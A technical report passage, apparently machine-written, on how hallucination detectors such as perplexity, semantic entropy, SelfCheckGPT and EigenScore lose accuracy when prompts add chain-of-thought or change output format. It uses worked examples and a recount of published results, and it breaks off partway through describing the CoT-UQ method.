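# Keeping hallucination detectors valid when prompts change the output format

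## What hallucination detectors measure and how a prompt changes it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Some of what it writes is wrong but reads as fluently as the rest. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning answers, or claims within them, that are false or unsupported by the given source but presented as true. A hallucination detector gives an output a score meant to be higher when the output is a hallucination. An application can use the score to withhold an answer, attach a warning or run a search before replying.

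Researchers develop most hallucination detectors on one style of output, often short, direct answers to factual questions. People then apply them to step-by-step reasoning, JSON (a text format for structured data) or several paragraphs of prose. The detectors' scores come from quantities such as token probabilities and the disagreement between repeated answers. These quantities depend on whether the answer is true, but also on the output format, meaning the reply's length, layout and reasoning steps, and where the answer appears in it.

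### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination has no agreed definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 frameworks for the concept, and adopts the broadest reading, which is any error the model makes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "confabulations", claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer changes with something irrelevant such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. A misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time is not a confabulation, and a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers will miss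 it.

Hallucinations also differ in what the answer is wrong about, which can be a source document or the world. *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports an older distinction between output that contradicts a source and output that cannot be verified from it. Suppose an article reports that a company opened a factory in March, and a summary adds that the factory employs 400 people. The figure may be right, but the article does not support it. If the article has the wrong month and the summary copies it, the summary is faithful to the article but false. A detector that checks whether a document supports the output can therefore be useless for finding factual errors, and vice versa.

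### How each family computes its score

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sorts detectors by the access they need: the text of the reply, the token probabilities, or the model's internals. Detectors that use the internals require open weights, which is largely why the controlled evidence on prompts and detectors comes from open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and not from the biggest commercial systems.

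The cheapest detector uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. For a reply of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, define perplexity as

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},x).$$

This is the average surprise per token. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, raise 2 to the power of this average, which changes the scores but not how the answers rank. The formula divides by $T$ because a long reply tends to be less probable as a whole than a short one. This division builds an assumption about output format into even the simplest detector. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it amounts to asserting that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, and that the practice has some empirical success but "little theoretical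 justification".

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues use, is a consistency-based detector. It samples several replies to the same prompt and measures how much they disagree.

1. Sample a number of replies (they use ten) at a temperature high enough for the replies to differ.
2. Put two replies in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. A language model or a smaller classifier trained on entailment makes that judgement.
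3. Estimate the probability $P(C_i)$ of each cluster and compute $-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$.

The cluster probabilities can come from the token probabilities or, in the "discrete" variant, from the share of samples in each cluster. In an example from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model asked for the capital of Canada produces "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These four strings have three meanings, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the discrete entropy is 1.04 (natural logarithms throughout). *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to put the score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.75 here. If all four samples had been "Toronto", the score would have been zero even though the answer is wrong.

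*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a reply by checking it against 20 other replies sampled from the same prompt. In one version, an entailment classifier gives the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Both versions average these values over the samples to get the sentence's score.

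EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, measures disagreement without comparing any text. A language model computes a vector, the hidden state, at every token and every layer. The method samples $K$ replies (ten in the original experiments), takes the hidden state of the last token of each at a middle layer, and forms the $K\times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors. The score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I),\qquad \alpha=0.001,$$

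or equivalently the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the regularised matrix. If all $K$ vectors coincide, all but one of the eigenvalues equal 0.001 and the score is low. Replies that differ in meaning should spread the vectors out and raise it.

A self-evaluation detector asks a model a follow-up question about its answer. The simplest kind asks the model to state how confident it is in the answer it just gave. A variant called P(True) shows the model its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" instead of a stated number. Farquhar and colleagues' version also shows the model several alternative answers it sampled.

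None of these methods needs labelled examples, although P(True) may include a few in its prompt. A trained probe needs many more. Researchers collect answers, mark each as correct or wrong, record the hidden state $h$ at some layer and token, and fit a small classifier, typically $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The choice of token matters a good deal. Researchers commonly use the last token of the reply or the last token of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues also use the tokens that state the answer itself, which this report calls the answer span. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the span is "Hartford".

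Finally, some checkers compare an answer with a source document. Manakul and colleagues describe earlier work that runs an entailment classifier with the document as premise and the claim as hypothesis. A natural score is one minus the probability of entailment. SelfCheckGPT's formula drops the classifier's "neutral" class. That would be a poor choice here, because a claim that the document neither entails nor contradicts is unsupported.

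### One question, four prompts

Cheng and colleagues discuss the question "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" The correct answer is *The Kentuckian*. Suppose a model wrongly names *The Indian Fighter*, another 1955 western. The replies below are invented, but each is typical of what its prompt produces. The answer span is in bold.

| Prompt variant | Reply |
|---|---|
| Direct: title only | **The Indian Fighter** |
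| Step by step | Matthau began on the stage. He moved into films in the mid-1950s, often as a villain in westerns. His first movie was therefore **The Indian Fighter**. |
| JSON | {"actor": "Walter Matthau", "first_movie": "**The Indian Fighter**", "year": 1955} |
| Long prose | Walter Matthau, born in New York in 1920, made his screen debut in **The Indian Fighter**, with Kirk Douglas. He later won an Academy Award for The Fortune Cookie. |

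The model makes the same mistake four times. What goes into each detector's score is different every time.

| Detector | Direct | Step by step | JSON | Long prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The title | The title and all the reasoning | The title, braces, quotation marks and field names | The title and every other claim |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled titles | Sampled arguments, unless someone extracts the conclusion | Sampled records with all their fields | Sampled passages that agree only in part |
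| SelfCheckGPT | A fragment | Each step, then the conclusion | A record, not a sentence | Each sentence separately |
| EigenScore, or a probe on the last token | End of the title | Full stop after the title | Closing brace | Full stop after a true sentence about an award |
| Stated confidence | The title | The title and the argument for it | The record | The passage, unless the query names one claim |
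| Checker with a source document | The title, once joined to the question | Each step and the conclusion | Each field, once turned into a statement | Each claim |

A longer reply reduces the effect of a wrong answer on perplexity. As a made-up example, suppose the title takes 4 tokens, which have an average surprise of 1.5 when it is wrong and 0.5 when it is right. Under the direct prompt, a wrong answer scores 1.0 higher than a right one. In a reply of $T$ tokens whose other tokens stay the same, the gap shrinks to $4/T$: 0.2 in a 20-token JSON record, 0.1 in a 40-token chain of reasoning, and 0.083 in a 48-token paragraph. The smaller gap alone doesn't change the order of the answers, but variation in the other tokens from one question to the next can. If the average surprise of the paragraph's 44 other tokens rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.092, more than the 0.083 gap between a wrong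 title and a right one. Fixed boilerplate such as braces and field names should therefore mostly shift the level of the scores, while free prose should also add noise.

Results from Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. Perplexity was the best of the detectors they compared on TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words, but it did poorly on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are longer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in more than answer length. For example, CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage to answer from.

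The position of the answer matters most for methods that read a single token. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on free-form replies and varied only the token from which they took the hidden state. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, with 0.5 as chance. For Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe from the last generated token to the end of the answer span raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on a set of mathematics problems. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the gain was slight, from 0.81 to 0.83. Restricting a probability score to the answer span usually helped too, though on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes, one such score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 for Mistral. The experiment changed which tokens the detector used, not the prompt, but it suggests how much performance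 a detector could lose when a prompt puts a closing brace or an extra sentence after the answer.

The prompt can still affect a detector that reads only the answer span, because the probability of a token depends on everything before it. If the reasoning has already mentioned *The Indian Fighter* as the likely debut, the title is nearly certain when it appears again in the answer, and its high probability reflects the preceding text at least as much as any knowledge of Matthau's career. This is one possible explanation for why step-by-step prompting weakens many detectors in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Stated confidence also depends on the preceding text. In their Matthau case, a prompt that asked the model to split the question into subproblems produced a reply with the phrase "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The answer was wrong, and they report that the stated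 certainty may rise from 0.2 to 1.0.

Repeated sampling still produced some disagreement on that question. The right title appeared in 3 of the 15 samples drawn for EigenScore and in 1 of the 20 drawn for SelfCheckGPT. Even if the remaining samples in each set had agreed with one another, discrete semantic entropy over the titles would be 0.50 for the first set and 0.20 for the second. A pipeline that clusters whole replies can put two replies with the same title in separate clusters, because their chains of reasoning may not entail each other. It would then report uncertainty about the answer when only the reasoning differs. This problem is worse in long prose. Farquhar and colleagues found that resampled sentences of a biography might concern family one time and profession the next, so they split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy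 of fresh answers to those questions.

A format can also change the spread of samples by fixing how precise an answer has to be. When Farquhar and colleagues asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, one sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. Their method put the year and the full date in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Those three samples alone have a discrete entropy of 0.64. A JSON schema with a field for the year would reduce that entropy to zero without adding to the model's information about BSkyB.

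Shorter answers do not always agree more, however. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports a control experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was shown examples of short answers. The examples changed the length and style of its replies, but on the generative tasks they did not reduce the diversity of the samples as fine-tuning did, and the detectors did not improve correspondingly. SQuAD was the exception. Its answers are spans of text already in the prompt, and the examples alone made the output uniform. Anyone comparing two prompts should therefore measure both the length and the diversity of the answers.

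The prompt also changes the error rate. According to Cheng and colleagues' figures, 69.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known entities, were wrong without step-by-step prompting and 65.0% were wrong with it, as judged by text matching. The detector therefore receives a different mix of right and wrong answers to the same questions.

### Measuring a detector on ten answers

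To evaluate a detector, researchers need a correctness label for each answer, which can come from string matching, a judge model or a person. For example, a detector that gives scores between 0 and 1 might give four wrong answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six correct ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong under this prompt, is 40%.

There are 24 ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. By comparison, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They asked every model for a single brief but complete sentence.

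An application also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. A threshold of 0.5 flags four answers, three of them wrong. Recall, the share of wrong answers flagged, is 3/4. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers flagged, is 1/6. If both rates stayed the same but the base rate were 10%, a hundred answers would yield on average 7.5 justified flags and 15 false alarms, and a flagged answer would be wrong one time in three instead of three times in four. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will keep working. Halving all ten scores would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but no score would reach 0.5.

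Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores, read as probabilities, are from the observed frequency of wrong answers. If we sort the ten original scores into two bins, split at 0.5, the upper bin has an average score of 0.75, and 75% of its answers are wrong, so its gap is zero. The lower bin has an average score of 0.217 and an observed frequency of 0.167, a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin gives an ECE of 0.03. Halving the scores would raise it to 0.185. Perplexity and EigenScore are not probabilities, so calculating their ECE requires mapping them onto a scale from 0 to 1 first. Cheng and colleagues stretch the range between the 3rd and 97th percentiles over that scale and clip the values outside it. The ECE of such a detector therefore depends partly on the mapping.

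### Rewording a prompt and changing the format

A prompt variant is one of several prompts that ask the same question with different wording or a different output format. When only the question's wording changes, each detector still measures the same part of the reply, though the answer and its probability may change. For example, "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" and "In which film did Walter Matthau make his debut?" both produce a bare title if the prompt says to give only the title. Asking for JSON or a paragraph changes the part each detector measures.

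Research on rewording prompts gives only limited evidence about whether detectors stay valid when the output format changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates answers that stay the same across prompts from those that depend on the prompt, and tests whether detector scores differ between the two groups. But it computes all the scores under one default prompt structure, so it measures the stability of the answers rather than the detector. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reruns the detectors with a second image-description prompt, which asks for the most obvious objects first and background details after. Results for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B were very similar, but both prompts ask for a description, so this is evidence only about similar prompts. The same experiments give some reason to worry about larger changes, because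 a token's position alone did as well as or better than at least one detector that reads the model's internals. There is no reason to expect a score that partly tracks position to stay valid when a prompt moves the answer.

In practice, whether a prompt edit counts as a change of wording or of format depends on its effect on the replies. Adding "briefly" to a question looks like a rewording, but it can shorten the reply from a paragraph to a phrase. It is safer to compare the lengths of the replies and the positions of the answer spans before classifying the edit.

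Benchmarks with many formats also do not show whether the format itself affects a detector. OpenHalDet covers short answers, option labels, reasoning, code and tool calls, but the type of task determines the format. Li and colleagues pair TriviaQA with short answers and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write reasoning steps before its answer. If a detector does worse on GSM8K, the cause could be the reasoning steps or the arithmetic. To separate the two, an experiment must put the same questions to the same model under both kinds of prompt.

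## Step-by-step prompting and eight detectors that need no training

Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to four models with and without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts and scored the answers with the same eight detectors. They report that AUROC fell with CoT in 440 of 768 comparisons. The average loss was only about 0.01, but some detectors lost more than 0.1 in some settings while others gained as much. At least three mechanisms could cause these drops, and each needs a different fix.

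### The prompts, models and scores

The experiment used three CoT prompts, none with worked examples. The plain version adds "Think about it step by step". Least-to-Most prompting asks the model which subproblems it must solve before it can answer. Minimum Reasoning Path Prompting (MRPP) asks the model to reason in multiple steps and carry out as many basic operations as possible in each step.

Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B are ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the fourth is a small DeepSeek model trained to reason. The questions came from TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval, and the models also summarised news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. Each answer received two correctness labels, one based on text matching and the other on semantic similarity to the reference. These labels can differ widely. With plain CoT, 37% of Llama-8B's HaluEval answers were correct by text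 matching and 77% by semantic similarity.

Five of the eight scores are perplexity, EigenScore, stated confidence and the two versions of SelfCheckGPT, which use an entailment classifier (NLI) and a yes-or-no question to a language model (Prompt). The other three read the model's internals while it writes a single reply:

- Sharpness starts from the probability of each token and adjusts it by an entropy. The entropy is high when the model's activations for that token are spread over many of the preceding tokens, and low when they concentrate on a few.
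- The hidden score, from a method called LLM-Check, resembles EigenScore but compares the tokens of one reply instead of several replies. For a reply of $m$ tokens with hidden states in a matrix $H$, it is $\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$.
- The attention score, also from LLM-Check, measures how the model distributes its attention over the input.

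Cheng and colleagues left out trained probes because they doubted that probes generalise across tasks. They fixed the layers in advance, using the best ones from earlier papers: layer 17 for EigenScore, 26 for Sharpness, 15 for the hidden score and 23 for the attention score. This prevents picking layers after seeing the results, and it is how a team would use an off-the-shelf detector. But a layer that works for short answers may not be the best one after a chain of reasoning, so retuning might remove some of the losses. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in different models. Layer 15 is about halfway up the 32 layers of Llama-8B but less than a fifth of the way up the 80 layers of Llama-70B.

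### A pilot on multiple-choice questions

The pilot experiment used the simplest possible detector, the probability of the chosen option. In the CoT condition, the model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before being asked for an option in a final query. Cheng and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one and treated the most probable letter as the answer. They also computed the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one option. Plain CoT had the following effects on Llama-8B.

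| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy | Entropy (×100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 90.2% → 95.0% | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.800 → 0.761 |

The model became more accurate and more confident, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell most on ARC-Challenge, but that fall is also the least certain. Wrong answers dropped from about 111 to 27, and with only 27 errors the usual approximation gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. The fall on MMLU is half as large, at 0.04, but more convincing, because it is based on roughly 2,700 errors before and 1,180 after and is about four times its standard error.

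Because the score is computed only from the option letter, the length of the reasoning cannot dilute it. A change in either the letter's probability or which questions the model still gets wrong must have weakened the score.

### AUROC on open questions

The main experiment covers free-form answers. These are the AUROCs by text matching, without CoT and with the plain CoT prompt.

| Detector | Llama-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-8B, PopQA | Llama-70B, PopQA |
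|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.756 → 0.699 | 0.754 → 0.729 | 0.713 → 0.672 |
| Sharpness | 0.753 → 0.695 | 0.754 → 0.726 | 0.713 → 0.672 |
| EigenScore | 0.704 → 0.676 | 0.708 → 0.730 | 0.672 → 0.725 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 0.772 → 0.693 | 0.653 → 0.544 | 0.729 → 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.822 → 0.779 | 0.629 → 0.694 | 0.650 → 0.643 |
| Stated confidence | 0.644 → 0.594 | 0.768 → 0.651 | 0.677 → 0.576 |
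| Hidden score | 0.594 → 0.572 | 0.665 → 0.634 | 0.611 → 0.653 |
| Attention score | 0.551 → 0.569 | 0.576 → 0.606 | 0.519 → 0.639 |

Stated confidence is the best detector for Llama-8B on PopQA without CoT, but with CoT it performs worse than perplexity, Sharpness, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT-NLI. The ranking of detectors under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to their ranking under another.

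Some detection scores also rose substantially. With semantic labels, perplexity's score rose from 0.634 to 0.755 for Mistral on HaluEval, and EigenScore's rose from 0.658 to 0.802 for Llama-70B on PopQA. The Mistral gain depends on the labelling method, since perplexity's score fell slightly, from 0.659 to 0.650, when text matching supplied the labels for the same answers.

Results were also mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A fine-tuned judge model rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. For Llama-8B, perplexity predicted truthfulness slightly better under all three prompts, though still close to chance, and predicted informativeness less well.

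### Score distributions and calibration

Cheng and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of the hidden and attention scores for wrong answers with and without CoT. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap that large would be if both samples came from the same distribution. The differences were significant at the 1% level. For Llama, the scores were fairly dispersed without CoT and tightly clustered with it.

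Such a shift can make a threshold useless, as halving the scores did in the earlier example, but the test does not measure how well the scores rank answers. The attention score's distribution, for example, shifted significantly, yet its AUROC rose slightly on average.

They report that expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in most settings. On the three question-answering datasets, it rose in 94 of 126 comparisons for Mistral but in only 65 of 126 for Llama-8B.

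The largest increases in ECE also reflect the base rate more than the detector. With semantic labels, the ECE of perplexity for Llama-8B on HaluEval rose from 0.195 to 0.669 under plain CoT, while the share of correct answers rose from 40% to 77%. Under Least-to-Most prompting, that share was 39% and the ECE was 0.165. With labels from text matching, the ECE under plain CoT was only 0.150, although the answers and scores were the same. If the error rate changes this much and a detector's scores don't, the detector will be badly calibrated no matter how well it ranks the answers.

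### Recounting the 440 declines

The headline figure of 768 comparisons comes from multiplying three prompts, four datasets, four models, two labelling methods and eight detectors, but the AUROC tables contain only 726. Seven detectors have the full 96 each, while stated confidence has 54 because the tables omit it for the summaries and for the DeepSeek model. The published breakdown gives 398 declines for the seven detectors, and stated confidence adds 42. The correct share of declines is therefore 440 out of 726, or 61%, rather than the 57% obtained by dividing by 768.

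Counting the declines directly in the AUROC tables gives a slightly higher total, 451 (62%). The published breakdown omits a few, such as three for perplexity on the DeepSeek model's summaries. Excluding that model barely changes the share (337 of 558, or 60%). The next table shows both counts alongside the average AUROCs, which are simple means over all models, datasets and labels. The CoT column also averages over the three prompts.

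| Detector | Declines, published | Declines, recounted | Mean AUROC without CoT | Mean AUROC with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 41 of 96 | 42 | 0.604 | 0.616 |
| EigenScore | 48 of 96 | 50 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Hidden score | 53 of 96 | 53 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 56 of 96 | 58 | 0.608 | 0.596 |
| Perplexity | 64 of 96 | 68 | 0.647 | 0.638 |
| Sharpness | 68 of 96 | 69 | 0.647 | 0.636 |
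| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 68 of 96 | 69 | 0.619 | 0.591 |
| Stated confidence | 42 of 54 (from the AUROC tables) | 42 | 0.645 | 0.607 |

Over all 726 comparisons, the average change is a fall of 0.009. The count of declines doesn't reflect the size of the changes because it gives every fall the same weight. Under MRPP, for example, it counts one decline for Llama-8B on TriviaQA, where the AUROC of Sharpness with semantic labels fell from 0.7922 to 0.7918, and also one for the same model on PopQA, where stated confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.627.

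The 726 comparisons are also not independent. The three prompts share a baseline, and both labelling methods grade the same answers. Perplexity and Sharpness are nearly the same detector. For Mistral on the question-answering sets, their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.25 percentage points. A significance test that treated the comparisons as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation degrades most, that internal-state methods are also susceptible, and that consistency-based methods are more robust. The figures support the first conclusion, since stated confidence and SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which they group with self-evaluation here, decline most often and have the largest average losses.

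The rest of the ranking is less certain. EigenScore held up well, but the attention score, which uses only internals, declined less often, and the hidden score declined less often than SelfCheckGPT-NLI. On TriviaQA with text matching, SelfCheckGPT-NLI declined in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. Grouping the scores by the information they use fits the results better. Scores based on the probabilities of the reply's own tokens usually fell, while the hidden and attention scores showed no consistent direction. But those two scores were already weak, and a detector near 0.5 has little room to fall. Even after CoT, perplexity has a higher average than either.

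The averages also cast doubt on the paper's claims that perplexity consistently underperforms without CoT and that more advanced detectors lose their advantage over it once the model reasons. Perplexity and Sharpness already have the highest averages without CoT. Other detectors beat them in particular cases, such as SelfCheckGPT-NLI on TriviaQA with text matching, but not in general.

The tables could hide worse failures than they show. None of the 968 AUROCs is below 0.5, although dozens are within 0.02 of it and chance alone should have put some below. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels, so that an AUROC of 0.4 became 0.6. The reported correlations support this. For Mistral without CoT, the hidden score's correlation with correctness is +0.11 on HaluEval and −0.21 on the news summaries, yet both AUROCs are above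 0.5 (0.565 and 0.605). An application must decide in advance whether a high score means "wrong". If a prompt reversed a detector, the application would trust wrong answers and reject right ones, and an AUROC calculated this way would not show it.

### Dilution by the reasoning

The simplest explanation for perplexity's losses is dilution, as in the four-prompt example but over more tokens. Suppose the model gives each token of a wrong four-token answer a probability of 0.3, for an average surprise of 1.20 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and each token of a right one 0.9, for an average of 0.105. Now put 96 tokens of reasoning before the answer, each with a probability of 0.9:

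$$\frac{4\times 1.204+96\times 0.105}{100}=0.149,\qquad \frac{4\times 0.105+96\times 0.105}{100}=0.105.$$

The gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.044, so small differences in the wording of the reasoning can outweigh it. If the average surprise of the reasoning were normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of only 0.05 nats, the AUROC would drop from 1 to about 0.74.

Scoring only the answer span fixes dilution, provided that software can find the span and that its tokens still reflect the model's uncertainty. Finding the span is easy if the prompt asks for a label such as "Final answer" and harder otherwise.

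### Confidence gained from the model's own reasoning

After a chain of reasoning, the probabilities of the answer's tokens may differ little between right and wrong answers. Suppose that, once the reasoning has named the answer, the model gives each token of a wrong title a probability of 0.95 and each token of a right one 0.98. The average surprises are then 0.051 and 0.020, a gap of 0.031. This is even smaller than the gap in the diluted example, although the score uses only the answer's tokens. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the words before a "yes" may fully justify an extremely high probability for it.

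*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found the same pattern with option letters: reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option, especially when the choice was wrong. In one example, the reasoning did not really lead to any of the options, yet the model gave its choice a probability of 94%. When it reasoned correctly, the probability was over 99%. So the score still carries some information, but in a very narrow range near the top, where a threshold set on direct answers would be useless.

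The best test of this mechanism comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with and without CoT and computed the token-based scores over the answer span alone, which rules out dilution. Its main measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), tracks how fast the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, where "agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the majority answer.

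| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR, perplexity | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.711 → 0.211 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.498 → 0.176 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.406 → 0.178 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

(The accuracies are for single answers; those for the majority vote differ by up to about three points.)

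To find the cause, they took 3,900 OK-VQA cases in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked every exact mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. On these cases, the PRR of the answer's total probability was 0.498 without CoT and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised the PRR with CoT to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers and their labels stayed fixed, so the recovery must come from the change in the text before the answer.

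The evidence is weaker on mathematics. Masking the answer also helped on MathVista, but random masking made the ranking much worse there, presumably because it removed numbers the solution needed.

Longer reasoning does not in itself seem to raise confidence. Welch and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower confidence, while more frequent mentions of the answer went with higher confidence, even among wrong answers. They stress that confidence rises by about the same amount on average for right and wrong answers, but this does not explain why the ranking of answers changes. An equal rise for every answer would leave the ranking unchanged, so the rise must vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. One such reason is how often the reasoning repeats the answer.

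### Whether the remaining errors are simply harder

A rival explanation is that the CoT prompt changes which errors remain, without degrading the detector's signals. The prompt corrects some errors, probably the ones the model was least sure about, which were also the easiest to detect. The remaining errors are confident misconceptions, which any detector that relies on the model's uncertainty would miss under either prompt.

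The earlier example of ten answers, which had an AUROC of 0.875, shows the effect. Suppose reasoning corrects the two wrong answers with the highest scores, lowering their scores to 0.1 each, and leaves the other eight answers and their scores unchanged. The two remaining wrong answers score higher than a correct answer in 13 of 16 pairs. The AUROC therefore falls to 0.81 and recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 3/4 to 1/2, even though the scores are no less informative about the eight unchanged answers.

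This account fits the ARC-Challenge pilot well, since three quarters of the errors disappeared, but it fits other results less well. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Least-to-Most prompting left Llama-8B's accuracy almost unchanged (90.2% to 89.9%), yet the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.762.

On TriviaQA, Llama-8B's error rate, measured by text matching, fell from 20.6% to 18.4% with the prompt. Assume that the prompt corrected 2.2% of the answers, that these had all scored higher than every correct answer and then received low scores, and that nothing else changed. Perplexity's AUROC would then fall from 0.756 to roughly 0.73, but the reported value is 0.699. Errors that are harder to detect could explain the rest of the drop only if the prompt also replaced many old errors with new ones, which the change in the overall error rate can't show.

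The image experiments provide stronger evidence against the explanation that the remaining errors are harder. On the pet photographs and on OK-VQA, reasoning made the model slightly less accurate, yet the ranking by perplexity collapsed. The masking experiment provides even stronger evidence, because the set of errors is the same before and after masking. Harder errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least for scores based on token probabilities. They may well explain part of the loss where CoT raises accuracy a lot, but no one has measured that part for the eight detectors. A direct test would calculate AUROC only on questions that the model gets right under both prompts or wrong under both.

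For someone running an application, the distinction affects how to fix the problem more than how much harm it does. A better way of reading the reply can recover a signal that the reasoning hides. But if the model makes the remaining errors with full confidence, no score based on its uncertainty will detect them, and the application needs an outside source to check against.

### Agreement between samples, and asking the model

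The detector based on agreement between sampled answers held up best in the image experiments, improving on three of the four datasets. This is probably because each sample contains a new chain of reasoning. One chain may end in *The Indian Fighter* and another in *The Kentuckian*, each with near-certain final tokens, but the answers still disagree. Averaging the token probabilities of the ten samples does not help, because it measures each chain's confidence in its own conclusion. On MathVista, the score of one such detector fell from 0.440 to 0.279, while the agreement detector's score nearly doubled.

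This supports what Cheng and colleagues observed about EigenScore, but with two qualifications. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust, yet its PRR halved on the pet photographs. If reasoning leads every sample to the same wrong breed, agreement will be high even though the answer is wrong. They also extracted the final answer from each sample before comparing, whereas a method that compares complete replies is also affected by differences in the reasoning. Both approaches require considerable computation, since ten samples now mean ten chains of reasoning.

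The two studies disagree about self-evaluation. In the text experiments, stated confidence degraded more than any other detector. In the image experiments, the corresponding score, a version of P(True), improved on MathVista from 0.473 to 0.557, changed little on OK-VQA and MMMU-Pro-Vision, and fell sharply only on the pet photographs, from 0.709 to 0.314. The difference may depend on whether the model is shown its reasoning when it judges its answer. In Welch and colleagues' formula, the follow-up query contains the question, the image and the answer. Adding the reasoning would give the model a persuasive argument for the answer it is supposed to doubt. The models, tasks and scores also differ, so this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by asking for confidence with and without the reasoning in the query.

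### Repairs that use the reasoning

Some researchers have tried to use the reasoning instead of removing it. In *CoT-UQ*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) observe that most tokens in a chain of reasoning are filler, which distorts an average over all the tokens. Their method has four steps.

1. The model answers in numbered steps and labels its final answer.
2. The same model extracts the keywords from each step.
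3. It rates the importance of each keyword to the final answer from 1 to 10.
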